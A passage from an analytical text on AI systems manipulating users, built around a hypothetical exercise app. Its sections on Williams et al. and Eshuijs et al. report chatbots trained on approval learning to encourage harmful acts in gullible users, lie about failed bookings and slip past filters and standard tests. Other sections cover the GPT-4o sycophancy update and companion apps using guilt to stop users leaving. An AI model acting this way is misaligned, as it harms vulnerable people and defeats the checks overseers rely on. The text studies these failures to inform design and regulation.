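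These experiments are direct evidence that a program can learn to steer real people through their habits of choice. But the players had only small sums at stake, and the adversary had much more control over the game than an app has over Ruth's day. The 70% figure measures how often the adversary's steering worked, not how much people lost. Someone who mostly chose the target could still collect about 25 of the 50 rewards, as many as someone choosing at random would. In the squares game, the adversary did better against the network (76%) than against people. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a network trained on ordinary play may predict badly once an adversary pushes people into unfamiliar situations.

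The method could also work on a more vulnerable group. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had already used networks of this kind to model the choices of 67 people with unipolar or bipolar depression. The 2020 adversaries did not use those data, but someone else could train an adversary against such a model.

### Chatbots rewarded for pleasing simulated users

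Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded their adversaries for steering people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more ordinary goal, users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, had it hold new conversations and trained it again.

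| Setting | What the simulated users tended to reward | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip or a table | Good news, although the booking tool always failed out of sight | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
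| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. Most conversations had only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones did not clearly make the behaviour worse, perhaps because that training was unstable. The false bookings are deception rather than exploitation in the sense used here, since they would fool anyone who couldn't see the error. The other three settings depend on users' short-sightedness or liking for agreement. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than tampering because the chatbot exploited flaws in how users gave feedback and did not lastingly change the users.

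In the first setting, they then made most users reward honest help, while a small minority, whom they called gameable, still rewarded encouragement of harmful wishes. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else appropriately. It also did this when it was not told the users were gullible.

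How the training examples were selected helps explain why so few users could matter. Each round sampled 160 conversations per setting and kept the ten highest-scoring as positive examples. If 2% of users were gameable, about three of the 160 conversations would involve them. If all three scored in the top ten, they would make up almost a third of the examples the chatbot learned to imitate.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix in standard safety-training data. This improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the training material. The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering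 stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Ordinary tests would have missed the targeting. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, probably because the tests lacked the cues that set off the behaviour. Checking the chatbot's written reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

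These results show that a model trained on approval can learn to exploit a weakness and to target the users who have it. They don't measure how common such weaknesses are in real people, because the researchers built them into the simulated users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details were unrealistic, including the booking tool that never worked.

### A retest with more models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings, leaving out the bookings, with 11 chatbots of different sizes. Half of the simulated users were gameable. In one example, a trained chatbot told a 23-year-old aspiring model to "go for it" when she asked about smoking to stay thin, but it advised a cautious new parent to ask a healthcare provider about managing stress.

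The effect of model size depended on the setting. The researchers measured how much more harmful the chatbot's replies were to gameable users than to others. Larger models had a smaller gap when the chatbot acted as a therapist (rank correlation with size of −0.84), but a bigger gap when it gave general advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). These figures come from only 11 models in five families, so the exact values are uncertain.

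To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the general-advice setting more like the therapy setting. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The results came close to the therapy pattern only after they also added notes about vulnerable users and removed differences in writing style. They infer that larger models respond more carefully to an explicit warning but are also better at detecting and exploiting an implicit cue, such as a user's wish for validation. A chatbot version of Ruth's app might therefore be careful with a profile marked "vulnerable" but still exploit cues in how she writes on a bad evening.

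In the therapy setting, two models without safety training learned much more harmful behaviour than safety-trained models of the same size. But testing a chatbot before the reward training would not have been enough to predict how harmful it would become, because three models of one family started with no gap between them and then diverged sharply. Asking the user questions also raised ratings in both advice settings, so harmful behaviour was not the only way to earn approval.

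The retest used models of at most 14 billion parameters, from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so its results may not apply to the largest models of 2026. Williams and colleagues had found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Both studies also depend on simulated users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work suggesting that training with such users is promising, but small changes in their behaviour can alter a result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users are unusually polite. When the researchers told them to be less polite, 11 of 18 test tasks moved into a different difficulty category. That experiment measured whether AI agents completed tasks, so it does not show whether simulated users would lead a study to overstate or understate harmful advice. In the retest, the language model that supplied the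 ratings also agreed poorly with a second model given the same job.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a related problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

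OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Changing the weights can have this effect even if every signal stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has a weight of 20%, the candid answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8.

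OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was a poor check on a model trained on such ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

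The cause remains uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that several changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, may have combined to produce the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the new signal from thumbs ratings, which could have shown how much that signal contributed.

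It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described them as a normal part of how it shapes its models and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account calls the reward signal "additional". *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who understood this to be the first time the company had added such a reward and who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

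The episode is therefore good evidence that a deployed model became too agreeable, moderate evidence that training on approval contributed, and weaker evidence of exploitation. Encouraging an angry person's anger does influence them through their mood, but neither account reports that the model singled out vulnerable users or measures what happened to them afterwards. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could discourage flattery that people come to regret, although optimising over a longer period can create other problematic incentives.

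### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of support, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

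They then audited six popular apps. On each app, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations, chatting for four exchanges before sending a farewell. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something left to say. Such replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

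To measure the effect on people, the researchers used their own chatbot, which 1,161 adults chatted with for 15 minutes before sending a farewell. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

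| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the person back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begging the person not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest and did not make them more likely to want to quit. A system rewarded for longer chats would probably choose it, even if its designers added a penalty for lost customers. People rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, so asking them directly could detect manipulation that measuring their intention to quit missed.

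The extra time did not reflect enjoyment. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, curiosity explained only a small part of the hint's effect, about six or seven extra seconds and 0.3 messages. Anger explained some of the additional messages after every manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where people had written back after a manipulative reply, they repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. The follow-up experiment also found the hint equally effective after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long attachment.

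This is evidence that the replies can delay real people who are trying to leave. The harm in the experiment was small, since even the hint added less than a minute and a half, and people were paid to take part. It is also ordinary politeness to answer somebody who says they have one more thing to tell you. The effect could be more serious for a lonely person who faces such replies every night, but the experiments did not test this.

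### Where a tactic came from

The audit cannot show whether the apps learned these tactics. A company might have instructed its chatbot to keep people talking. The chatbot might also have picked up clinginess from stories in its training text or, in apps that offer user-created characters, from a character's description. Training on session length could also have produced these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that Flourish's clean record reflects its focus on wellness, but one such app is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

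| Evidence | Who was steered | Origin of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Real people in simple games | Learned, with steering as the goal |
| Williams and colleagues; Eshuijs and colleagues | Simulated users | Learned from simulated approval |
| GPT-4o update | Real users of a product | Probably learned in part; exact cause unknown |
| Companion apps, audit | A simulated user of real products | Unknown |
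| Companion apps, experiments | Real people in an online study | Chosen by the researchers from the audit |

None of these sources follows a commercial system as it learns its users' weaknesses and then exploits them in the same people. Better tests on people would not be enough to show this happening. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India that separately measure how often a model uses manipulative cues and whether people's beliefs or behaviour change. Neither measure would show whether the model had learned the cues from a reward for engagement.

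A company could test whether training its chatbot on session length makes it more manipulative by auditing its replies to users' farewells before and after that training, with everything else unchanged. With 200 farewells in each audit, a rise in manipulative replies from 15% to 30% would be more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Outsiders usually cannot run this test because they have no access to the earlier version or the reward.

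Ruth's app would be easier to check because it stores the probability of every message. A reviewer could see that the app was more likely to show the cartoon dog after late nights, and could ask Ruth, on a day when she had slept well, whether she wanted the app to do that.

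## Where help ends and manipulation begins

Ruth might say that she would rather not see the cartoon dog after late nights, or that at least it gets her outside. Her answer is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the app has manipulated her, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Three cases show how they disagree.

On a rested Sunday, Ruth tells the app to ignore her excuses. It now sends blunt messages such as "You said no excuses" on days when she would otherwise stay at her desk. Another version of the app sells a yearly subscription. It has learned that Ruth is least likely to refuse at eleven at night after a missed walk, so it makes the offer then. During an anxious month, the app learns that a guilt message, "You let yourself down today", gets her out of the door, although nobody at the company chose her as a target.

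### Four accounts of manipulation

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Sunstein has defended a version in which an influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The late-night offer fits, since it arrives when Ruth is too tired to weigh it up. The account applies easily to a system without intentions because it depends on what happens in the person. But defaults also work without much reflection, and many are harmless. A manipulator can also work through a person's reasoning, for example by telling Ruth only the true facts that favour buying.

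In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Ruth can see the late-night offer but not why it came at eleven. A learned influence can be hidden without anyone hiding it, because even the engineers may not know about it until they read the log.

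Some familiar tactics are not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips, continual nagging and threats to sulk, which the victim usually notices. On a pressure account, these are manipulative because they make refusal unpleasant without making it impossible. Manipulation doesn't require intention on this account either, but the account is hard to apply to Ruth's request, because she asked for the pressure herself.

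On the philosopher Robert Noggle's trickery account, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator regards as a mistake, such as more guilt than a missed walk deserves. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it avoids counterexamples to the others, but argues that it still fails. The trickery account is also the hardest to apply to a learning system, because the app has no view of how much guilt Ruth ought to feel. On this account, only a person, such as the copywriter, could have tricked her.

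| Account | Request | Late-night offer | Guilt message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No: it carries out her own decision | Yes, if she is too tired to weigh it up | Unclear: guilt can cloud thought or prompt it |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes: she can't see the reason for the timing | Partly: she sees the message but not why she gets it |
| Pressure | Yes, but at her request | Little | Yes |
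| Trickery | No | Only if somebody at the company meant to mislead her | Only if the writer thought the guilt excessive |

The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits learning systems better. He treats manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it gives the person good reasons. A bandit fits this description closely, since its reward doesn't depend on whether a message gave Ruth a good reason to walk. But this is also true when the bandit selects a sensible planning message, so carelessness describes how the bandit chooses messages better than it separates good messages from bad ones.

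### Manipulation without a manipulator

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. This avoids the question of whether a system has a mind.

Carroll and colleagues suggest finding incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how a system's actions affect the world and how the world affects its reward. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if it can raise its reward by influencing that thing. The app may have such an incentive over Ruth's guilt, because a message can change her guilt and her guilt can change her steps. It has none over the weather, which affects her steps but can't be changed by a message. Carroll and colleagues add that a system with little power over people has little incentive to change them.

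*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts a definition of intent that does not require consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. This separates chance from a systematic pattern. An app that sends guilt messages at random will sometimes upset an anxious person. If an app learns to send them more often because they raise her step count, and would send fewer if they stopped working, the pattern is not accidental.

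Whether a simple bandit plans in the required sense is debatable. It estimates the effect of each message and chooses on that basis, but it does not work out how a message will act on Ruth's feelings. If "intends" is read generously enough to cover the bandit, then it also intends the effect of every useful reminder, so intent alone cannot identify manipulation. Covertness helps, but only as a rough guide. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* calls it a good proxy that can backfire in some cases, and the guilt message is a plausible example because it works openly.

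The most defensible conclusion is that a system without intentions can have a manipulative influence, but people are to blame for it. The company may not be at fault when the app first learns to use the guilt message. The company is harder to excuse once the pattern appears in the log and nobody acts on it, or if it never checks the log.

### The hypernudge argument

The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued that systems of this kind need separate treatment. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, used that term for nudging driven by large-scale data analysis. A hypernudge is a changing series of nudges, and it involves three kinds of feedback. A person's responses reshape the choices she sees, the operator collects data that it can use for other purposes, and patterns across the population feed into everybody's nudges. Her argument has roughly these premises:

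1. Nudges work partly through habits and biases that people do not notice while choosing.
2. A system that keeps learning from one person can find the nudges that move her most, and replace them when they stop working.
3. The person sees only the nudge she receives, and cannot compare it with what she would have seen yesterday or what others see today.
4. People need to notice an influence to resist it, and others need to see it to object on their behalf.

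If all four hold, fixed nudges threaten autonomy less than ones that are continually updated, personalised and hard to see. A cafeteria that puts cake by the till treats all its customers alike, and any of them can photograph the counter and complain, whereas Ruth's noon message exists only on her phone. IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging* notes that Yeung frames this as a threat to freedom, and connects it with wider worries about government by algorithm.

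The second premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered people in simple games, but PEARL's learned messages did at best modestly better than random ones. The third premise has an exception. Ruth cannot see how the app chose her message, but an auditor with access to its stored probabilities can learn more about that choice than anyone could learn about a cafeteria manager's motives.

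*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues against them that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim. Ruth, for example, might fall for the late-night offer once and go on running her life exactly as before. The offer could still have wronged her without making her less autonomous, and the reply leaves open whether it did.

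### The case for personalised help

Sunstein considers it a misconception that nudges are covert or manipulative. Reminders and warnings, for example, are plainly visible. His example of satellite navigation is a strong reply to Yeung. The device is personalised, updates continually and rarely explains its route, yet drivers find that it helps them get where they want to go, and they can ignore it at any junction. An app also can't avoid influencing people, because sending Ruth nothing at noon leaves her under the influence of her office and calendar.

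Mills's distinction between personalising the choice and personalising the delivery strengthens this defence. Suppose 70 of 100 users would benefit from a prompt to walk, while the other 30 have injuries and would do better to rest. Prompting everyone to walk gives 30 people the wrong advice, while a system that identifies the right advice for 90 of the 100 reduces that number to 10. Anyone who cares about people's own goals then has a reason to prefer the personalised version. Personalised delivery can also reduce the burden, since one prompt at 12:40 that Ruth finds useful may replace several at bad times.

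But the device succeeds when it gets the driver to the destination he chose, whereas the company chose the reward for Ruth's system. If that reward is for a subscription, better targeting may move her further from what she wanted. Personalised delivery also lets the system search for weak moments while promoting the same option to everyone. Sunstein's and Mills's case is therefore strongest when the system learns how to help a person reach a goal she set herself, and weakest when it learns when she will give in to a goal set by the operator.

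Nudging someone when their resolve is low can be acceptable. A prompt suggesting a coping strategy may help a smoker most during a craving, and it supports a decision to quit that the smoker has already made. Ruth has not decided to buy a subscription, so the late-night offer uses her low resolve for somebody else's purpose.

### Disclosure, endorsement and an easy exit

Operators often defend an influence by pointing out that they disclosed it, that users later approved of it, or that anyone could opt out. Each defence is stronger in some cases than in others.

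Disclosure would probably spoil the late-night offer, because few people would buy after reading "We are showing you this now because you rarely refuse when you are tired". A company's reluctance to print that sentence is a reason for suspicion. Telling Ruth that she gets guilt messages because they work on her might help her discount them, or it might give her one more thing to feel bad about. People who recognise a tactic may still not act on that knowledge, as with the companion apps' parting hint.

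*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a direct test of disclosure. People talk to a chatbot meant to steer them, and the researchers measure changes in their beliefs to judge whether an interface that exposes the chatbot's tactics can counter its influence. The paper's definition of AI manipulation requires an objective hidden from the user, so a company could satisfy a rule based on that definition by announcing its objective without revealing its tactics. To disclose enough, the company would have to tell Ruth both that it gains from a sale and how it picked the moment.

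If Ruth is glad of the blunt messages a month later, her approval supports their use because it matches what she asked for beforehand. Her approval of the guilt message may be a product of the app's influence, as with the streak-lover who rated her weeks highly after the app had changed her wants. It would be more convincing if she gave it after several weeks without guilt messages, knowing how the app had selected them. Even then, she might be glad of the exercise and still object to the method. If a subscriber who accepted the late-night offer is satisfied, that shows the product was good, but it doesn't make the sale fair.

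An easy exit matters most when Ruth has asked for the messages, because without one the app would be holding her to a promise she could no longer take back. But the exit also undermines the service she asked for, since she may want to switch the messages off at exactly the moment she had in mind on Sunday. One compromise is to let her silence the day's messages at once but keep her standing instruction in place until she changes it on another day. She then loses nothing by refusing to walk, and her Sunday decision still counts.

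Being able to exit helps less in the other two cases. Ruth can dismiss the late-night offer with one swipe, but the app timed it for when she would not. An easy way to refuse does not guarantee that a person is in a state to refuse. Sometimes very few people use an exit at all. In an Armenian news report, mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an unnamed official says that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose its non-personalised feed. The figure comes from a single second-hand report, and it does not show how many of the rest feel trapped, since some may prefer the personalised feed.

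The request is help as long as Ruth can withdraw it. The late-night offer is manipulation on most of the accounts, and the swipe does not change that. The guilt message is harder to classify, because it is visible and gets her to do something she values. The pressure account gives the best reason to count it as manipulation, since the app gets its result by making an anxious person feel worse when a planning message might have worked.

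### Consenting to a policy that will change

Ruth could avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance. But when she signs up, nobody can tell her what the app will do in week six, because that will depend on what it learns from her responses. Suppose the app has a bank of 12 messages, one of which uses guilt, and starts by choosing each with equal probability. Over 90 noons, she would expect seven or eight guilt messages. If the app later sent that message with probability 0.7, she would expect 63 over the same number of noons. She could not have given informed consent to that policy, even though the message was in the bank when she agreed.

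People consent to open-ended influence. Somebody who hires a personal trainer does not approve each instruction in advance, but knows what the trainer is for and expects the trainer to notice distress and hold back. Ruth can give similar consent to the app if she knows which parts will stay fixed, such as the reward, the messages it may use, the information it reads about her and the maximum number of messages it may send. Within those limits the policy could change without a new agreement, because asking again after every nightly update would only teach her to click "agree". If the company changed the reward from steps to renewals, it would need to ask again, even if the bank of messages stayed the same.

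Exploration raises a different problem because it makes Ruth the subject of an experiment. Early in her programme, the worse messages the app tries may be offset by better ones later. On day 90 she has no later messages to improve, so anything the app learns can benefit only other users or the company. If a consent form includes the sentence "we vary your messages to find what suits you", that sentence is no longer true on day 90, though it was on day 5.

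In a research trial, participants know they are in a study, and an ethics board has usually considered the risks. A commercial user may have agreed only to terms of service that mention "improving our products". If the app is choosing between two polite reminders, a short explanation is probably enough. Testing guilt-inducing messages to see who responds is harder to justify, because anxious users are identified by upsetting them, and the app can't exclude them beforehand without already knowing who they are. Withdrawal is also incomplete if the app pools data, because what it learned from Ruth may still affect other people's messages after she leaves.

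### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both provisions apply only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under (a), the distortion must also come from appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

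| Element | Request | Late-night offer | Guilt message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique, under (a) | Unlikely: open and requested | Arguable: timed to poor judgement | Arguable: selected because it works on anxiety |
| Vulnerability, under (b) | None | Tiredness is not on the list | Only if her anxiety amounts to a disability |
| Distorted behaviour | Unlikely: she made an informed choice on Sunday | Likely, if she would have refused when rested | Possible, if guilt overrides her judgement |
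| Significant harm | Unlikely | Unlikely from one ordinary subscription | Possible, if it worsens an illness or injury |

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret "purposefully" broadly enough to cover a tactic that nobody planned. They say that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example by gaming human feedback during reinforcement learning. The company therefore could not defend the guilt message merely by showing that the algorithm had found it. The guidelines place ordinary loneliness outside (b), because anybody can experience it, but leave open that exploiting it could fall under (a). The cartoon dog would thus have to be judged by its technique and its effects.

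The harm requirement is the main obstacle to applying Article 5 to Ruth's app. An unwanted walk or an unnecessary subscription does some harm, but probably not significant harm in the Act's sense. That could change if guilt drove somebody with an anxiety disorder to walk for hours on an injured foot, or if smaller harms built up over months. The Act also allows lawful medical treatment, which matters for programmes that press patients to change with their explicit consent. All three cases as first described would probably be legal under Article 5, including the two that are hardest to defend.

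### Addictive design and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers the design of whole platforms. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess risks and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Regulators don't have to prove that the platform manipulated a particular person. These duties wouldn't apply to a small walking app.

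The Commission has brought several cases under them in 2026, all of which have so far reached only the preliminary stage:

| Date | Platform | Preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed |

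In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It also found the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, which supports the view that giving users a way to stop can be weak protection. NL Times (2026), in *“Addictive design”*, reported the July finding against Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and said the company could be fined billions of euros.

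The November case concerns the choice of proxy. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness or body image. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* adds that viewing time counts for more than pressing "not interested", and that the Commission suggests, among other remedies, that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal. In effect, the Commission is asking TikTok to rely less on observed choice and more on stated preference. TikTok disputes the findings and can reply before any decision. A confirmed breach could cost it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

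By about the start of December, Meta had settled a separate case by promising simpler tools for reporting illegal content. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that the addiction case was continuing.

Consumer law may eventually reach smaller companies. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Article 10 would fit the late-night offer better than the AI Act does, because it does not mention significant harm. It would fit the guilt message better if the message makes Ruth renew than if it only makes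 her walk.

The proposal is narrower on personalisation. It would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profile uses sensitive categories of data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the proposal's article on advertising does not include it.

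Users could also switch off addictive features. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) gives the example of persistent prompts that encourage excessive spending. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an off switch leaves the responsibility with users, when the design is meant to undermine their choice. Her group wants such features off until a user explicitly turns them on. Ruth would then decide whether she wants the prompts at all, perhaps when she is rested, instead of having to find a setting on an evening when she is tired.

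In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope, coherence and ability to protect people effectively. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text, and under the current draft the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

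## Designing the reward and limiting what the system may do

A system can comply with the law and still optimise the wrong measure. Designers can reduce that risk by choosing a better reward, restricting what the system may do and checking its effects after launch. Oralytics, a toothbrushing programme for people at risk of dental disease, is a useful case because its developers have published many of their design decisions. It combines an electric toothbrush with a phone app, and a learning algorithm decides twice a day whether to send the person a prompt about brushing.

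### Turning brushing into a reward

Dentists recommend brushing for two minutes, twice a day. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, score the brushing after each decision point as

$$Q=\min(B-P,\ 180)$$

where $B$ is the number of seconds spent brushing and $P$ is the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. The cap of 180 stops the algorithm from gaining by making people brush too long.

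The team also considered scoring how evenly people brush the four quadrants of the mouth, but the toothbrush recorded this in only about 82% of pilot sessions. The reward is therefore the same whether someone spends two minutes brushing the whole mouth or just a few teeth. The trial's registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists mouth coverage among the components the researchers planned to explore separately.

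The algorithm learns from $Q$ minus a penalty for sending too many prompts:

$$R=Q-A\left(\xi_1\,\mathbb{1}\{\bar Q>111\}\,\mathbb{1}\{\bar A>0.5\}+\xi_2\,\mathbb{1}\{\bar A>0.8\}\right)$$

$A$ is 1 if the app sends a prompt and 0 if it does not. $\bar Q$ is the person's average brushing score over the past week, and $\bar A$ is the share of decision points at which they received a prompt. Both give more weight to recent data. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term applies to people who already brush well and have received prompts at more than about half of recent decision points. The second applies to anyone who has received prompts at more than about 80% of them. In 2022 the team planned to set both weights, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, to 100, subject to more data.

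Suppose someone averages 115 seconds of brushing and has received prompts 60% of the time. With those weights, another prompt carries a penalty of 100, so it would have to add more than 100 seconds of brushing to offset it, but this person's average session is only 65 seconds below the cap. If they had received prompts 85% of the time, the penalty would be 200, which is more than the highest possible score, so no prompt could offset it. The penalty acts almost like a limit on frequency, though the algorithm's linear reward model can only approximate such sharp thresholds.

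Trella and colleagues judge the design by total brushing quality, without subtracting the penalty. The penalty represents brushing lost later if people tire of the prompts, so that a bandit can account for that loss. Annoyance counts only if it affects brushing. A similar design for Ruth's app would not count her spoiled lunches as long as she kept walking.

### Testing the penalty in simulation

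Before the trial, the team had suitable toothbrush data from only 13 people. They used the 2,188 data points to fit a separate model for each person, covering whether the person brushed and how well. None of the 13 had received prompts, so the team had to invent how much each simulated person would respond to one.

They also invented the habituation effect. When a simulated person crossed the thresholds in the penalty, their responsiveness fell to 80%, 50% or 0% of its previous level, depending on the version of the simulation. A week later, it recovered if prompts had become less frequent and shrank again if they had not. For each pair of weights, the team ran 100 simulated trials with 72 people. Results were worst without a penalty in all three versions, and the best penalty was larger when habituation was stronger.

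This shows that the penalty helps if people tire of prompts at the thresholds the designers chose. If real people tire when they are prompted at 30% of decision points, the penalty starts too late. The simulation could not reveal that mistake because it used the same thresholds as the reward.

### What the trial found

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics used Oralytics for 70 days each. The algorithm pooled all the patients' data and updated its estimates once a week. Because of a fault in saving data, the analysis included only 72 of the patients.

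The team tested whether the algorithm had learned anything, using the same kind of test as the HeartSteps researchers. They reran the trial in simulation with the effect of prompts set to zero, and did this for 16 states. In the evening, for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, the algorithm's estimate of a prompt's benefit rose clearly above what chance produced. In the morning, for people who had brushed almost ideally, received more prompts and opened the app, it fell clearly below. For poor brushers in the morning who had received more prompts, an upward trend that looked just as convincing was consistent with chance. The estimates include the penalty in the reward, so a low one can reflect that penalty as well as people's brushing.

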